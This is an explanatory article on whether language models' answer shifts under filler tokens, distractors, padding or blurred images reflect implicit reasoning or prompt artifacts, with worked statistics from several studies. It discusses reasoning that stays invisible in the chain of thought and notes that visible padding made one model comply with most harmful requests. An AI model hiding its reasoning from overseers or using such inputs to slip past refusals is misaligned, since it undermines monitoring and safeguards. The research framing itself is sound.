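# Does a language model's shift under added noise show implicit reasoning or an effect of the prompt?

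## What is being claimed when a model's answer shifts after noise is added?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and its continuation of a question serves as an answer. To learn how the model produced that answer, researchers often change the input and see how the output responds. One such change is to add noise, which is material that carries no information about the right answer or that makes the existing evidence less reliable.

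*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) opens with a case of this kind. The model is asked to add two numerical facts, in a question like "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" The two numbers in the paper's example are 77 and 35, so the right answer is 112. The model got the sum wrong when it had to answer at once, but got it right when meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, was placed between the question and the answer.

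The dots contained no information about chemistry or addition. The changed answer alone doesn't establish that the model used them to think, retrieving 77 and 35 and adding them before writing down only the total, though that may well be what happened. On questions of this type, the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, one of the two models that Brauer and colleagues studied in depth, rose only from 21% to 24%. About 9% of the questions went from wrong to right, which implies that about 6% went from right to wrong. An example from that 6% could have illustrated the opposite claim, that dots stop a model from adding.

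### How a model gets from question to answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. To produce each token, it runs a forward pass, in which the input goes through a stack of layers (60 in DeepSeek V3). At every token position, each layer computes a new list of numbers called the hidden state. Through an operation called attention, each position can draw on the hidden states of earlier positions but not later ones.

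So it matters where the dots are placed. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains that a model can use filler after the question to compute something from the question and make the result available at the answer position. Filler at the start of the prompt can't be used this way because it comes before the question.

Dots also give a model room for more computations in parallel, but not for a longer series of steps that each depend on the last, because each dot passes through the same number of layers as any other token. Chain of thought, where the model writes out its reasoning before its answer, allows a longer series because each token the model writes is fed back into the first layer. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, therefore treat computation over filler as parallel and incompatible with reasoning in which a later token builds on the result at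 an earlier one.

A forward pass ends with a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the program then draws one of them, a step called sampling. The temperature setting controls the draw. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on the reliability of generated code, explains that at temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, and that higher temperatures flatten the distribution so that less probable tokens come up more often. The paper calls output at temperature 0 deterministic. That is true in theory, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that output still varies at that setting on the commercial services most people use to access these models. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, the remaining variation occurs only on the few items where two options are nearly tied.

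Few-shot examples and prefilling are used to keep a model from reasoning in writing. Few-shot examples are solved questions that come before the real one and set the pattern for the reply. Prefilling means writing the start of the model's reply, so that the model must continue from there. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, used both wherever the model allowed it. The model was given ten problems with bare numerical answers, then a new problem, then a reply that already began with "Answer:", so it only had to write the number.

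### What would count as implicit reasoning

Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, give a formal definition. The model π first produces a hidden trace h from the question x, and then an answer a that depends on both:

h₁, …, h_L ~ π(· | x), then a ~ π(· | x, h₁, …, h_L)

The sign "~" means "drawn from". Explicit reasoning has the same form, with written steps in place of the hidden ones.

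The formula alone is too broad, because every answer from a language model comes from hidden states, including a memorised capital city or a blind guess. The survey's text narrows it by requiring multi-step inference, but this leaves open how to recognise a step.

A testable version of the claim has two parts. First, the model computes an intermediate result, such as the 77 or the 35, without writing it in the output. Second, the answer depends on that result, so if an experimenter changed the 77 to a 50 inside the model, the answer should move toward 85. Brauer and colleagues looked for both by reading the hidden states at the filler positions and by transplanting them from one question to another. Both parts are necessary because the hidden states can contain a value that has no effect on the answer. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) could decode information about the answer from the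 filler positions, but they caution in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* that the model may not have used it.

Their term "invisible reasoning" is broader than "implicit reasoning" as used here. It includes any consequential computation in the hidden states that leaves no interpretable trace in the output, whether or not it involves an intermediate result. An experiment can therefore support invisible reasoning without settling whether there is implicit reasoning.

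The difference matters most when extra tokens only add computation. Pfau and colleagues began by asking whether the written steps in a chain of thought improve answers because they break the task into parts or because more tokens mean more computation. The same question arises for filler dots, and the extra computation might also have nothing to do with the problem. In one setting, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler from drawing on any of the text before it, including the question, and the gain remained. The filler in that setting therefore wasn't working out a partial result for that question.

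A correct guess is a separate case. One task in *Reading Between the Dots* is to give the last letter of the name of an Indian state's capital. There are only 26 possible answers, and some letters end place names far more often than others, so a model can sometimes be right without identifying the city. When Redwood Research published a dataset of questions that chain two or three facts, its author said he had tried to reduce spurious successes of this sort.

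The size of a gain also doesn't measure the amount of reasoning. Uplift is the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, over the same prompt without the added tokens. Greenblatt found that filler raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on a set of competition problems from 45% to 51%, an uplift of six points. But the model had already solved 45% of the problems with no filler and no written reasoning, and it may have reasoned implicitly to reach those answers too. A model could reason implicitly on every question it gets right and still gain nothing from filler.

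### Three kinds of noise and the inference from each

Filler tokens are a sequence that is the same for every question, such as dots, the numbers from 1 to 100, or a list of animals, so they can't carry information about any one problem. When adding them raises accuracy, researchers infer hidden computation. The first criterion Baherwani and colleagues give is that better performance with filler indicates invisible reasoning. But because added tokens also shift positions and attention patterns, they don't attribute the whole improvement to extra computation.

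A distractor is meaningful text that is irrelevant to the question. Suppose a word problem asks how many pens a shop sold over two days, and someone adds that five of the pens were green. If the model now subtracts five, a critic may conclude that it never reasoned and was only matching the surface of the text to familiar patterns. One mistake is weak evidence for that conclusion. A pupil who thinks the green pens are part of the problem and subtracts them is reasoning from a misreading. A model might also compute the right intermediate results on the clean version and fail only on the cluttered one, which would show that its reasoning is fragile rather than absent.

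Degraded evidence is task-relevant input made less reliable. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) asked models to judge quantities such as the position of a marker on a line, and blurred some of the images. If the marker is at 0.9 on a line from 0 to 1, in a series of trials that average 0.5, a model might estimate 0.8 from a sharp image and 0.7 from a blurred one. A good statistician would also rely more on prior expectation as the image got worse, so the shift looks like a sign that the model weighs its uncertainty. It might equally be a habit of giving middling numbers when the input is hard to read. Ma and colleagues regard the pull toward the middle as insufficient evidence by itself, partly because a very accurate model hardly shows it.

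The inferences drawn from filler and from distractors are hard to reconcile. In Greenblatt's tests on generated arithmetic, counting to 100 after the problem raised Opus 4.5's score from 47% to 59% and lowered that of Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, from 53% to 32%. If a gain shows hidden reasoning and a loss shows that there is none, then Opus reasons and Gemini does not, although Gemini scored higher without the counting. Nobody draws that conclusion, nor should they. But the example shows that the inference tends to depend on whether the score rises or falls, and a researcher can choose it after seeing the result.

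### The rival explanations

Several other factors can change a model's answer when noise is added. Some are prompt artifacts, meaning effects of the wording, layout, position, examples or scoring rather than of how the model processes the problem. Others, such as chance, are unrelated to the prompt. Each can shift the answer in either direction.

| Explanation | How it could make a wrong answer right | How it could make a right answer wrong |
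|---|---|---|
| Chance | A second draw happens to land on the right token | A second draw happens to miss it |
| General prompt sensitivity | Any edit nudges the probabilities, this time toward the right token | The same nudge goes the other way |
| A cue in the wording | A phrase marks the task as one that calls for care | The addition looks like part of the problem |
| Position and length | The answer slot moves, and attention falls more on the useful text | A long insertion draws attention away from the question |
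| Output format | The reply now has the form that the scoring program accepts | The reply is too long or in an unexpected form, and the program rejects it |
| Selection of samples | Researchers discard replies that break the rules, and hard questions drop out | Easy questions drop out |
| A shortcut in the task | The noise favours a common or associated answer, which is correct | The common answer is incorrect |

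Chance is the easiest explanation to underrate. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, two independent tries will go from wrong to right a quarter of the time. Over 1,000 such questions, about 250 answers would change from wrong to right and about 250 from right to wrong, though the second group tends to go unreported. Baherwani and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, so chance could produce such changes in their results. They used the same 1,000 problems in every condition of a task to make the conditions comparable.

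Some of the clearest evidence for general prompt sensitivity comes from questions that require no arithmetic. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) describes tests in which researchers added random characters or a false equation to questions of moral choice. Every one of these additions significantly shifted the preferences of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, between people of different wealth, while random characters did not shift those of DeepSeek V3.2. More room for hidden arithmetic is unlikely to explain the shift in Llama.

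Cues can be explicit. Greenblatt told the model in the standard prompt that the filler was there "to give you extra space to process the problem before answering". This describes the dots, but it also works as an instruction to take care. Even without that sentence, few-shot examples in which filler always comes before a correct answer could establish a procedure that the model then follows.

The way answers are scored can produce a shift even when the model's grasp of the problem hasn't changed. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), which compared seven models across 12 prompt templates, attributes much of the sensitivity reported in earlier work to scoring methods such as rigid answer matching, which can reject a correct reply because of its phrasing. In one model that Baherwani and colleagues tested, adding lists of animals or fruits cut multiplication accuracy from about 91% to almost zero, and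 the drop coincided with long replies that broke the required format.

Selection can raise measured accuracy even if no answer changes. Suppose a model gets 50 easy questions right and 50 hard ones wrong. With filler added, it writes out its reasoning on 40 of the hard questions despite being told not to. The researchers discard those 40 replies because they want answers without written reasoning. Accuracy rises from 50% to 83% (50 out of 60), though the model's answers to the remaining 60 questions are the same as before.

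A bare before-and-after comparison can't choose among these accounts, because it yields a single difference and all of them allow for it. The standard way to put this is as a ratio. A shift favours implicit reasoning over a rival only so far as

P(shift | implicit reasoning) / P(shift | rival)

is greater than 1. If a cue, a friendlier format and a hidden calculation would each be likely to raise accuracy by a few points, the ratio is close to 1 and a rise of a few points hardly alters the odds. More questions and a smaller p-value take care of chance and leave the other six rows of the table where they were.

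The comparison also changes several things at once. In the design of Baherwani and colleagues, the baseline prompt has no filler after the question or in the few-shot examples, so moving to the filler condition changes the examples, the length of the prompt and the text just before the answer. The rise in accuracy can be attributed only to these changes together. To credit any of it to computation over the dots, a researcher has to know how far answers would have moved under a change of similar size that gave the model nothing extra to compute with.

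## How much do answers move when nothing relevant has changed?

Sampling alone can make a model answer the same prompt differently on two runs, so some of the difference between its answers to a plain prompt and a noisy one would have occurred anyway. Rerunning the plain prompt gives a first estimate of how often answers change when nothing relevant has changed. This estimate is usually too low, because editing a prompt without changing its meaning also changes answers.

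### Picking questions because the model got them wrong

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. On the first run it gets about 600 wrong. A researcher studying failures reruns only those 600 with a row of dots added, and the model now gets 240 right. This isn't evidence that the dots helped, because each question still has a 40% chance of a correct answer, so a rerun without the dots would also have produced about 240. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, the tendency of cases chosen for an extreme result to look more ordinary the next time. If the researcher also reran the 400 questions that were dropped, the model would get about 240 of them wrong, and accuracy over all 1,000 would still be about 40%.

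Real question sets mix easy and hard items. If p is the chance of a right answer to a given question, the share of initially wrong answers that a rerun turns right is

Σ p(1 − p) / Σ (1 − p),

where the sums run over all the questions. Take 500 questions with a 10% chance and 500 with a 70% chance. Overall accuracy is again 40% and the model again gets about 600 wrong, but a rerun now fixes only about 150 of them, or 25%. If the model gave the same answer every time, a rerun would fix none. Accuracy therefore doesn't reveal the background recovery rate, and a researcher has to measure it by rerunning the unchanged prompt on the selected questions.

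The selection problem remains at temperature 0, even though reruns then almost always repeat the first answer. Some of the wrong answers will be near misses, where, for example, the wrong token had a probability of 52% and the right one 48%. Almost any edit will change a few of these to the right answer, and accuracy can't go down in a set that contains only wrong answers.

Totals are much steadier than individual answers. In the example with 1,000 equal questions, a rerun changes 480 answers but leaves accuracy unchanged. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* reran every baseline prompt at temperature 1 and compared how often the models chose one option over the other. The rate moved by 1.1 percentage points on forced choices about whom to save from death, by 1.7 points on BBQ, a benchmark for social stereotypes, and by 2.5 points on DailyDilemmas,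 a set of everyday moral conflicts. With samples of that size, a two-point effect on DailyDilemmas could come from rerunning the prompts alone.

### Gibberish, false sums and padding

The same researchers used the choices about whom to save in their tests with random characters and a false equation. Each question offered a choice between two groups of one to ten people who differed in age, gender or wealth. The random characters came at the start or end of the prompt, and the equation, "2 * 3 + 4/2 = 111", came at the end. All three models either had reasoning switched on or were told to think step by step.

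| Model | Significant shifts (p < 0.05) | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 of 18 | None |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 of 18 | Wealth, after gibberish at the end or the false equation |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 of 18 | Wealth, after all three additions; gender, after gibberish at the start |

That makes 11 significant results in 54 tests, where chance alone would give about three. But the 11 results aren't independent. The audit normally tests a cue in two directions, once for each group, but gibberish doesn't refer to either group, so the two directions amount to the same test run twice. All the shifts for one model and one factor are also measured from the same baseline rate, so if that rate is unusually high or low by chance, several of them could be significant at once.

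Still, drift of about one point is a poor explanation for the shifts in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Its preference for saving the poor fell by 5.4% after gibberish and by about 11% after the false equation. The equation also raised the rate at which it saved the larger group from about 80% to about 93%. The line of arithmetic may have drawn the model's attention to the numbers. The experiment doesn't test this, but it seems likelier than the extra tokens having helped the model count, which the last increase might suggest if seen alone.

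In a related test, the researchers replaced a relevant sentence (people in a survey preferred saving group A) with an irrelevant one of the same form (group A listens to more jazz). When Llama answered without written reasoning, the jazz sentence moved its choices more than the relevant one did. The shifts were 2.94 and 1.63 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of choosing a group), enough to raise a group's share from 50% to about 95% and 84%, respectively.

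Padding is a cleaner case because it comes before the question, so the model can't use it for hidden reasoning about the question. Programs that run several prompts at once add padding tokens to the shorter ones to make the lengths equal, and a mask normally hides these tokens from the model. In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) put up to 128 padding tokens before the prompt and deliberately left them visible, as a common programming error does.

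The answers still changed in many of the ten open models. Four padding tokens sharply lowered the quality of text from two Llama 2 models and a small Qwen model. When asked "Are you a human?", the smaller Llama 2 model returned nothing after eight padding tokens and mostly strings of digits after sixteen. Scores for Google's Gemma models hardly dropped and sometimes rose. Llama 3.1 8B refused most harmful requests when there were fewer than 32 padding tokens, but complied with 77.5% of them at 128.

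One of the paper's examples shows how easily a researcher could build a story on such changes. A grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab, and the question is which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't settle this, so the right answer is "can't be determined". Llama 3.1 8B responded as follows:

| Padding tokens | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | The grandfather |
| 1 or 2 | Can't be determined |
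| 4 or 8 | The grandfather |
| 16 | The grandson |
| 32 or 64 | The grandfather |
| 128 | Can't be determined |

Padding would seem to remove stereotyping if we compared zero tokens with one, but to cause it if we compared two with four. Each entry is a single response, so sampling may account for some of the switches.

The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to dots in a large current model. Developers normally mask padding during training, so visible padding is a stranger input than a row of dots, and the models whose performance fell most were old or small. Brauer and colleagues found no improvement on their tasks from filler placed before the question. But the padding results show that a token can change an answer without contributing to the solution.

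### The paraphrase baseline

Rewording is more common in prompts than gibberish or padding, and it also changes many answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 case descriptions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing, changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When the researchers left the gender alone and had a program paraphrase one sentence in each prompt, the model changed its answer on 14.1%, or about seven fewer patients. The 14.9% figure alone is therefore weak evidence of gender bias in diagnosis.

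Changing a patient's gender in a text also changes its words and tokens and slightly alters its rhythm, and the model may respond to any of these changes. Adding filler has the same problem. The paraphrase baseline is the rate at which answers change when a text is reworded but keeps its meaning. It estimates how much of the model's response would occur with any edit.

The baseline edit has to change as much of the prompt as the intervention does. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of reworded tokens from 5% to 60%, the share of answers that Llama 3.1 8B changed rose from 6% to 14% on whether a patient could manage at home, and from 5% to 13% on whether the patient needed a visit. If a researcher compares a heavy intervention with a light paraphrase, the intervention will look potent just because it changes more of the text.

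MedPerturb reported that language models were more sensitive than human experts to a patient's gender and style of writing. A later study compared the effects of such edits with those of matched paraphrases, using 100 patient descriptions, three yes-or-no decisions, four kinds of edit and two Llama models. With five ways of measuring change, this gave 120 tests. Only five showed a larger effect than paraphrasing, and all five involved the smaller model and an edit that added exclamations and words like "really". Neither swapping nor removing gender had a detectable effect beyond that of paraphrasing.

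They also made a more lenient comparison, with reruns of the unchanged prompt. Of 24 combinations of edit, decision and model, 14 showed an effect that exceeded the sampling noise, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. Harmless rewording could therefore have produced most of the effects that looked real next to a rerun. A filler study that controls only for sampling is open to the same objection.

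The paraphrase test can detect a strong effect. When the researchers kept the gender swap but changed the question to "Is this patient male?", the two models changed 87% and 96% of their answers, far above the baseline. The test can also detect a weak effect if it measures the probabilities of answers instead of counting changed answers. In a separate experiment with short biographies, swapping the subject's gender to female lowered the log-odds that Qwen3-32B assigned to "professor" over "nurse" by about half a unit, but changed answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. A count of changed answers misses a fall in an answer's probability from 95% to 85%, because the answer stays the same.

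A result no larger than the paraphrase baseline does not rule out a real effect. One hundred patients is a small sample, and a paraphrase may accidentally change the meaning of a medical description, which would raise the baseline and make a real effect harder to detect.

The method needs some adaptation for filler. A paraphrase replaces words, while filler adds tokens, often more of them than the question contains. Yang and colleagues' second baseline is closer in form because it adds a fixed irrelevant sentence at the start ("A family member came with me to the appointment."), but that sentence is short and has a meaning. The baseline also counts changes in either direction, while a claim about filler usually concerns a net gain, so a researcher needs to measure the net gain under several harmless rewordings as well. If ten rewordings change accuracy by between −2 and +3 points, a three-point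 gain from dots only matches the largest gain from rewording.

### Why an edit that keeps the meaning changes the answer

At temperature 0, an answer changes only when the edit makes a different token the most probable one. A shift of five percentage points can change an answer that had a probability of 52%, but not one that had 95%. This partly explains why the answers that change are mostly those where the top two tokens were already close in probability.

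That leaves open why prompts with the same meaning get different probabilities in the first place. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, approach this through the hidden states. If h₀ is the hidden state for one wording and h₁ the state for another, the log-probability of the right next token, log π, changes between them by approximately no more than

‖∇ log π(h₀)‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

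The first factor is how steeply the log-probability changes with the hidden state, and the second is the distance between the two states. If a model mapped all wordings of a question to nearly the same state, the second factor would be close to zero and the wording would hardly affect the log-probability.

The researchers put 500 questions from each of several datasets into 12 prompt templates and ran them through 11 small open models, the largest with four billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, on a set of science questions, the distance between the representations of different wordings grew from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. An image classifier they trained for comparison drew pictures of the same class closer together over most of its depth. They conclude that language models spread apart inputs with the same meaning, whereas a classifier would cluster them.

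This account is plausible but has gaps. The product is an upper bound, so a high value doesn't mean the answer must change much. The approximation also holds only for small distances, and 70 may not be small. Nor is that figure directly comparable with the classifier's, because Liu and Chu scaled every classifier state to length one, which caps the distance at 2. The language-model figure must therefore be unscaled, and some of the growth in distance could come from the hidden states getting longer from layer to layer. When Liu and Chu forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, sensitivity fell. This confirms that wording affects the answer through the hidden states, but it is weaker evidence about why the states move apart.

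The paper's most useful result here is that, in the models tested, the template typically influenced the next-token scores more than the question did. Adding filler to a prompt changes the template, so we should expect answers to move somewhat for that reason alone, at least in models of this size.

### Counting changes in both directions

If an edit only makes the model redraw each answer with the same chance of being correct, about as many answers should go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, whatever the mix of easy and hard questions. The expected number in each direction is Σ p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer on each question. An edit that really raises accuracy should move more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

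McNemar's test turns this into a calculation. The researcher runs both prompts on the same questions, sets aside every question whose result stayed the same, and asks whether the remaining changes are split more unevenly than fair coin tosses would be. With b changes from wrong to right and c from right to wrong, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 corresponds to p < 0.05.

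Brauer and colleagues used this test on DeepSeek V3's sums of two atomic numbers. With counting filler, 135 of 1,500 questions went from wrong to right, and the p-value was about 0.0005. These two figures imply that about 83 answers, give or take one or two, went from right to wrong. From these counts and the 21.1% accuracy without filler, we can reconstruct the full table, in which only the 135 comes directly from the paper.

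| | Right with filler | Wrong with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Right without filler | about 234 | about 83 |
| Wrong without filler | 135 | about 1,048 |

Of the 218 answers that changed, about 109 should have gone each way if filler had no effect on accuracy, with a standard deviation of √218 / 2, or about 7.4. The observed 135 is 26 above that, or 3.5 standard deviations. The formula gives (135 − 83)² / 218 = 12.4, for a p-value of about 0.0004. With 84 reverse changes, the p-value would be about 0.0006. The published figure lies between these two values.

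Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gain, but the 135 apparent rescues overstate its size. The table shows a net gain of 52 questions, or 3.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.5 to 5.4. If filler never harmed an answer, then 83 of the 135 rescues were ordinary churn, offset by the 83 losses. The model also lost about a quarter of the answers it had right without filler, which is a lot for something meant to aid reasoning.

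An unpaired test, which would compare 317 right answers out of 1,500 with 369 out of 1,500 as if they came from two unrelated sets of questions, would give a p-value of about 0.02. The paired test is more sensitive because it leaves out the 1,282 questions on which the two prompts gave the same result, which removes most of the variation in difficulty.

The test assumes that the questions are independent, but they aren't quite. The researchers built all 1,500 from about 90 chemical elements, so each element appears in about 33 questions. If counting filler helps the model recall facts about tungsten, its answers to the tungsten questions improve together, yet the test treats each one as separate evidence. The true p-value is probably somewhat higher than 0.0005. Resampling elements instead of questions would show how much higher.

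McNemar's test addresses only chance, so a prompt layout that is easier for the model could produce the same table. To address this, a researcher can compare the filler prompt with a harmlessly edited version of similar length, instead of the original, and count the answers that change between the two. Internal measurements of what the filler positions in DeepSeek V3 contain are a separate kind of evidence.

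### Trying many kinds of noise

When there is no effect, a p-value below 0.05 should occur one time in 20. A researcher who tries dots, counting and the alphabet as filler, each at several lengths, runs many tests, and any of them can give a false positive. With six independent tests of filler that has no effect, the probability that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. With 20 tests, it is 64%.

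The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. For two-fact addition, Brauer and colleagues list six conditions, with dots and counting at three lengths each, so the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.008. Taken at face value, their p-value of 0.0005 is well below this and would still pass with up to about 100 tests. Yang and colleagues corrected within groups of 12 tests, which set their threshold at about 0.004, and found five significant results. Without a correction, 120 tests would produce about six by chance.

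Bonferroni is strict when many of the effects are real. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/m, the second with 0.05 × 2/m, and so on, where m is the number of tests. The last p-value at or below its threshold counts as significant, as do all the smaller ones. Suppose six kinds of filler give p-values of 0.0005, 0.012, 0.020, 0.030, 0.2 and 0.6. The Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds for the first four are 0.008, 0.017, 0.025 and 0.033, so all four are significant, compared with only the first under Bonferroni.

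Correcting for multiple tests can substantially change the share of results that count as significant. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* reports how often a model with no initial preference was significantly easier to push toward one option than the other. With the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, that share fell from 44.4% to 43.0% on choices about whom to save, from 39.3% to 28.6% on BBQ, and from 8.8% to 3.4% on DailyDilemmas. The counts for gibberish use the uncorrected 0.05 threshold, so GPT-5.2's one significant test out of two after gibberish deserves less trust than Llama's six out of six on wealth.

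Neither correction fixes the estimate of the effect's size. If six kinds of filler are all useless and each measured uplift carries an independent error of one percentage point, the best of the six will on average show a gain of about 1.3 points. This is regression to the mean again, except that the researcher is now selecting the luckiest filler instead of the unluckiest questions. The same bias inflates a real gain when it is the largest of several. To get an unbiased estimate, a researcher has to pick the best filler on one set of questions and measure its uplift on another.

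## When the evidence is degraded, does the shift show that the model weighs uncertainty?

When blurring an image makes the evidence for an estimate less reliable, we can calculate how far the estimate should move, which we can't do for dots added to a prompt. A researcher can then compare the model's shift with a predicted direction and size. Even so, a shift of the right size on average is weaker evidence that the model weighs uncertainty than it looks, because several simpler rules produce the same average.

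### How far an estimate should move

Suppose markers appear on a line at positions that follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μₚ and variance σₚ². This distribution is called the prior, because it describes what an observer can expect before looking. The observer then takes a reading x of one marker, with a Gaussian error of variance σₓ². The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is

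estimate = w·x + (1 − w)·μₚ, where w = σₚ² / (σₚ² + σₓ²).

With a prior mean of 0.5, a prior standard deviation (SD) of 0.1 and a reading of 0.8, the formula gives:

| SD of the reading | Weight on the reading | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.56 |

So if blur doubles the reading's error from 0.05 to 0.1, the estimate should move from 0.74 to 0.65. Markers at 0.7 are more common than markers at 0.9, so a blurred reading of 0.8 is more likely to come from a marker at 0.7 that the observer read too high than from one at 0.9 read too low.

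People behave roughly like this. *Sensory reliability takes priority over the central tendency effect* reports that people's estimates moved further toward the prior when they used the less reliable sense, which was hearing for judging space and vision for judging time.

The same reasoning covers two sources of evidence about one quantity, such as a picture of the line and a description of it in text. If their errors are independent, the best combination weights each source by the inverse of its variance:

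estimate = w·x_text + (1 − w)·x_image, where w = (1/σ²_text) / (1/σ²_text + 1/σ²_image).

Say the text gives 0.70 with an SD of 0.05 and the image gives 0.80 with an SD of 0.1. The text then gets a weight of 400/500, or 0.8, and the estimate is 0.72. If blur doubles the image's SD to 0.2, the weight on the text rises to 0.94 and the estimate falls to about 0.706.

The weights greatly affect how precise the estimate is. Before the blur, the combined estimate has an SD of 0.045, slightly lower than that of the text alone. An observer who always gave the text and picture equal weight would have an SD of 0.056 before the blur and 0.103 after it, and would be more precise using only the text.

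### Nine models and four estimation tasks

Ma and colleagues looked for both patterns in nine models, none newer than 2025. The models estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two line lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path through a maze, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript. The first three tasks came as text, an image, or both.

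Each task had three sessions, with values drawn evenly from a short, medium or long range. The ranges overlapped, so the same marker could appear in sessions with different averages. At every trial, the prompt included earlier trials from the session and the model's answers to them. The model could build a prior from these earlier trials.

The researchers asked the models to answer with only a number and switched off written reasoning where they could. They couldn't switch it off for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, so they ran it at its lowest reasoning setting. Its results are therefore less informative about implicit reasoning than those of the other eight models.

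They then changed the conditions in three ways:

- They blurred the images, either by a constant amount or more and more as the session went on.
- They lengthened the history in the prompt to 20 earlier trials, shortened it to 3, or reversed the order of the trials.
- They edited the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before the questions. One version warned that the data were noisy and told the model to "behave like a Bayesian observer". Another gave a range for the ten previous values, which in some runs was deliberately wrong.

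To describe the answers, the researchers fitted three kinds of observer model. A linear observer answers wx + b, plus random error. A static Bayesian observer uses the weighted average above with a fixed prior. A sequential Bayesian observer revises its prior after every trial with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity through noisy readings:

new estimate = old estimate + K·(reading − old estimate).

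Here K lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the old estimate is uncertain relative to the reading. With an old estimate of 0.4, a reading of 0.8 and a K of 0.8, the new estimate is 0.72.

The first two observers are hard to tell apart because the static Bayesian formula is itself a straight line, with slope w and intercept (1 − w)μₚ. Any answers that fit it fit a linear observer equally well, and a linear observer doesn't have to represent uncertainty. A better fit for the Bayesian family must therefore come mainly from the sequential version or from variants with extra transformations. Ma and colleagues accept that a good fit under fixed conditions doesn't prove Bayesian behaviour, and rely instead on how the fitted weight changes when conditions change.

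### The Bayesian Consistency Score

Their measure of this change starts from the weight on the prior, w_prior, which is 1 − w in the notation above. Five of the manipulations should raise it or at least not lower it: the two kinds of blur, the longer history, the instruction to be Bayesian and the correct numerical range. For each one they compute

Δw = w_prior (changed condition) − w_prior (original condition)

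and give a score s of

- +1 if Δw ≥ 0,
- −1 if Δw < 0,
- 0 if w_prior in the changed condition is above 0.9, because the model is then almost ignoring the stimulus.

The Bayesian Consistency Score (BCS) is the sum of s over the five manipulations. It runs from −5 to 5 for one task and from −15 to 15 across the three tasks with images. The totals in the table below are sums of the published task scores.

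| Model | Line ratio | Marker | Maze | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.2 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| Phi 4 Multimodal | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5 VL 32B | −2.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.9 | 1.6 |
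| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.7 | −1.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Every total is positive, and the average is 5.6. If no manipulation scored zero, about 10 of the 15 shifts went the predicted way on average. More accurate models generally scored higher.

If w_prior varied only at random, a model would still score 5.0 on a task about one time in six. All five shifts are measured from the same original condition, so the score is 5.0 whenever the original value is the lowest of the six. If the shifts were independent, the chance would be only about 3%. Four of the 27 task scores are 5.0, which is about what random variation would produce. But random variation would produce −5.0 equally often, and no score is below −2.0. There does seem to be a real tendency in the predicted direction, though individual scores are an unreliable measure of it.

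The scoring rule also favours models whose w_prior hardly changes. A weight that stays the same earns +1, so a model with a fixed weight would get a perfect 15. This especially helps very accurate models, because their w_prior is close to zero and can't go below it, so almost any movement is upward. Some of the link between accuracy and the BCS may therefore come from this floor rather than from better handling of uncertainty.

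Only two of the five manipulations degrade the evidence. A high BCS could come mostly from the longer history and the edited system prompts, so the two blur results matter more here than the total. Ma and colleagues report that in the line-ratio task, many models gave the image less weight when it was blurred and the text was still available, as expected of a model that weighs its sources.

### Accurate models that combined cues poorly

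The direction of a shift is easier to predict than its size. The cue-combination results test the size, and the most accurate models didn't always do well on that test.

Ma and colleagues measure error relative to always answering with the middle of the range, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than that baseline. In the maze task, GPT-5 Mini had an error of 0.01 from text and 0.2 from images. If we treat these errors as standard deviations, the inverse-variance formula gives the image a weight of about 0.25%, so a good observer would rely almost entirely on the text. When the prompt included both, the picture still influenced GPT-5 Mini's answers to some extent, and they were less accurate than with text alone.

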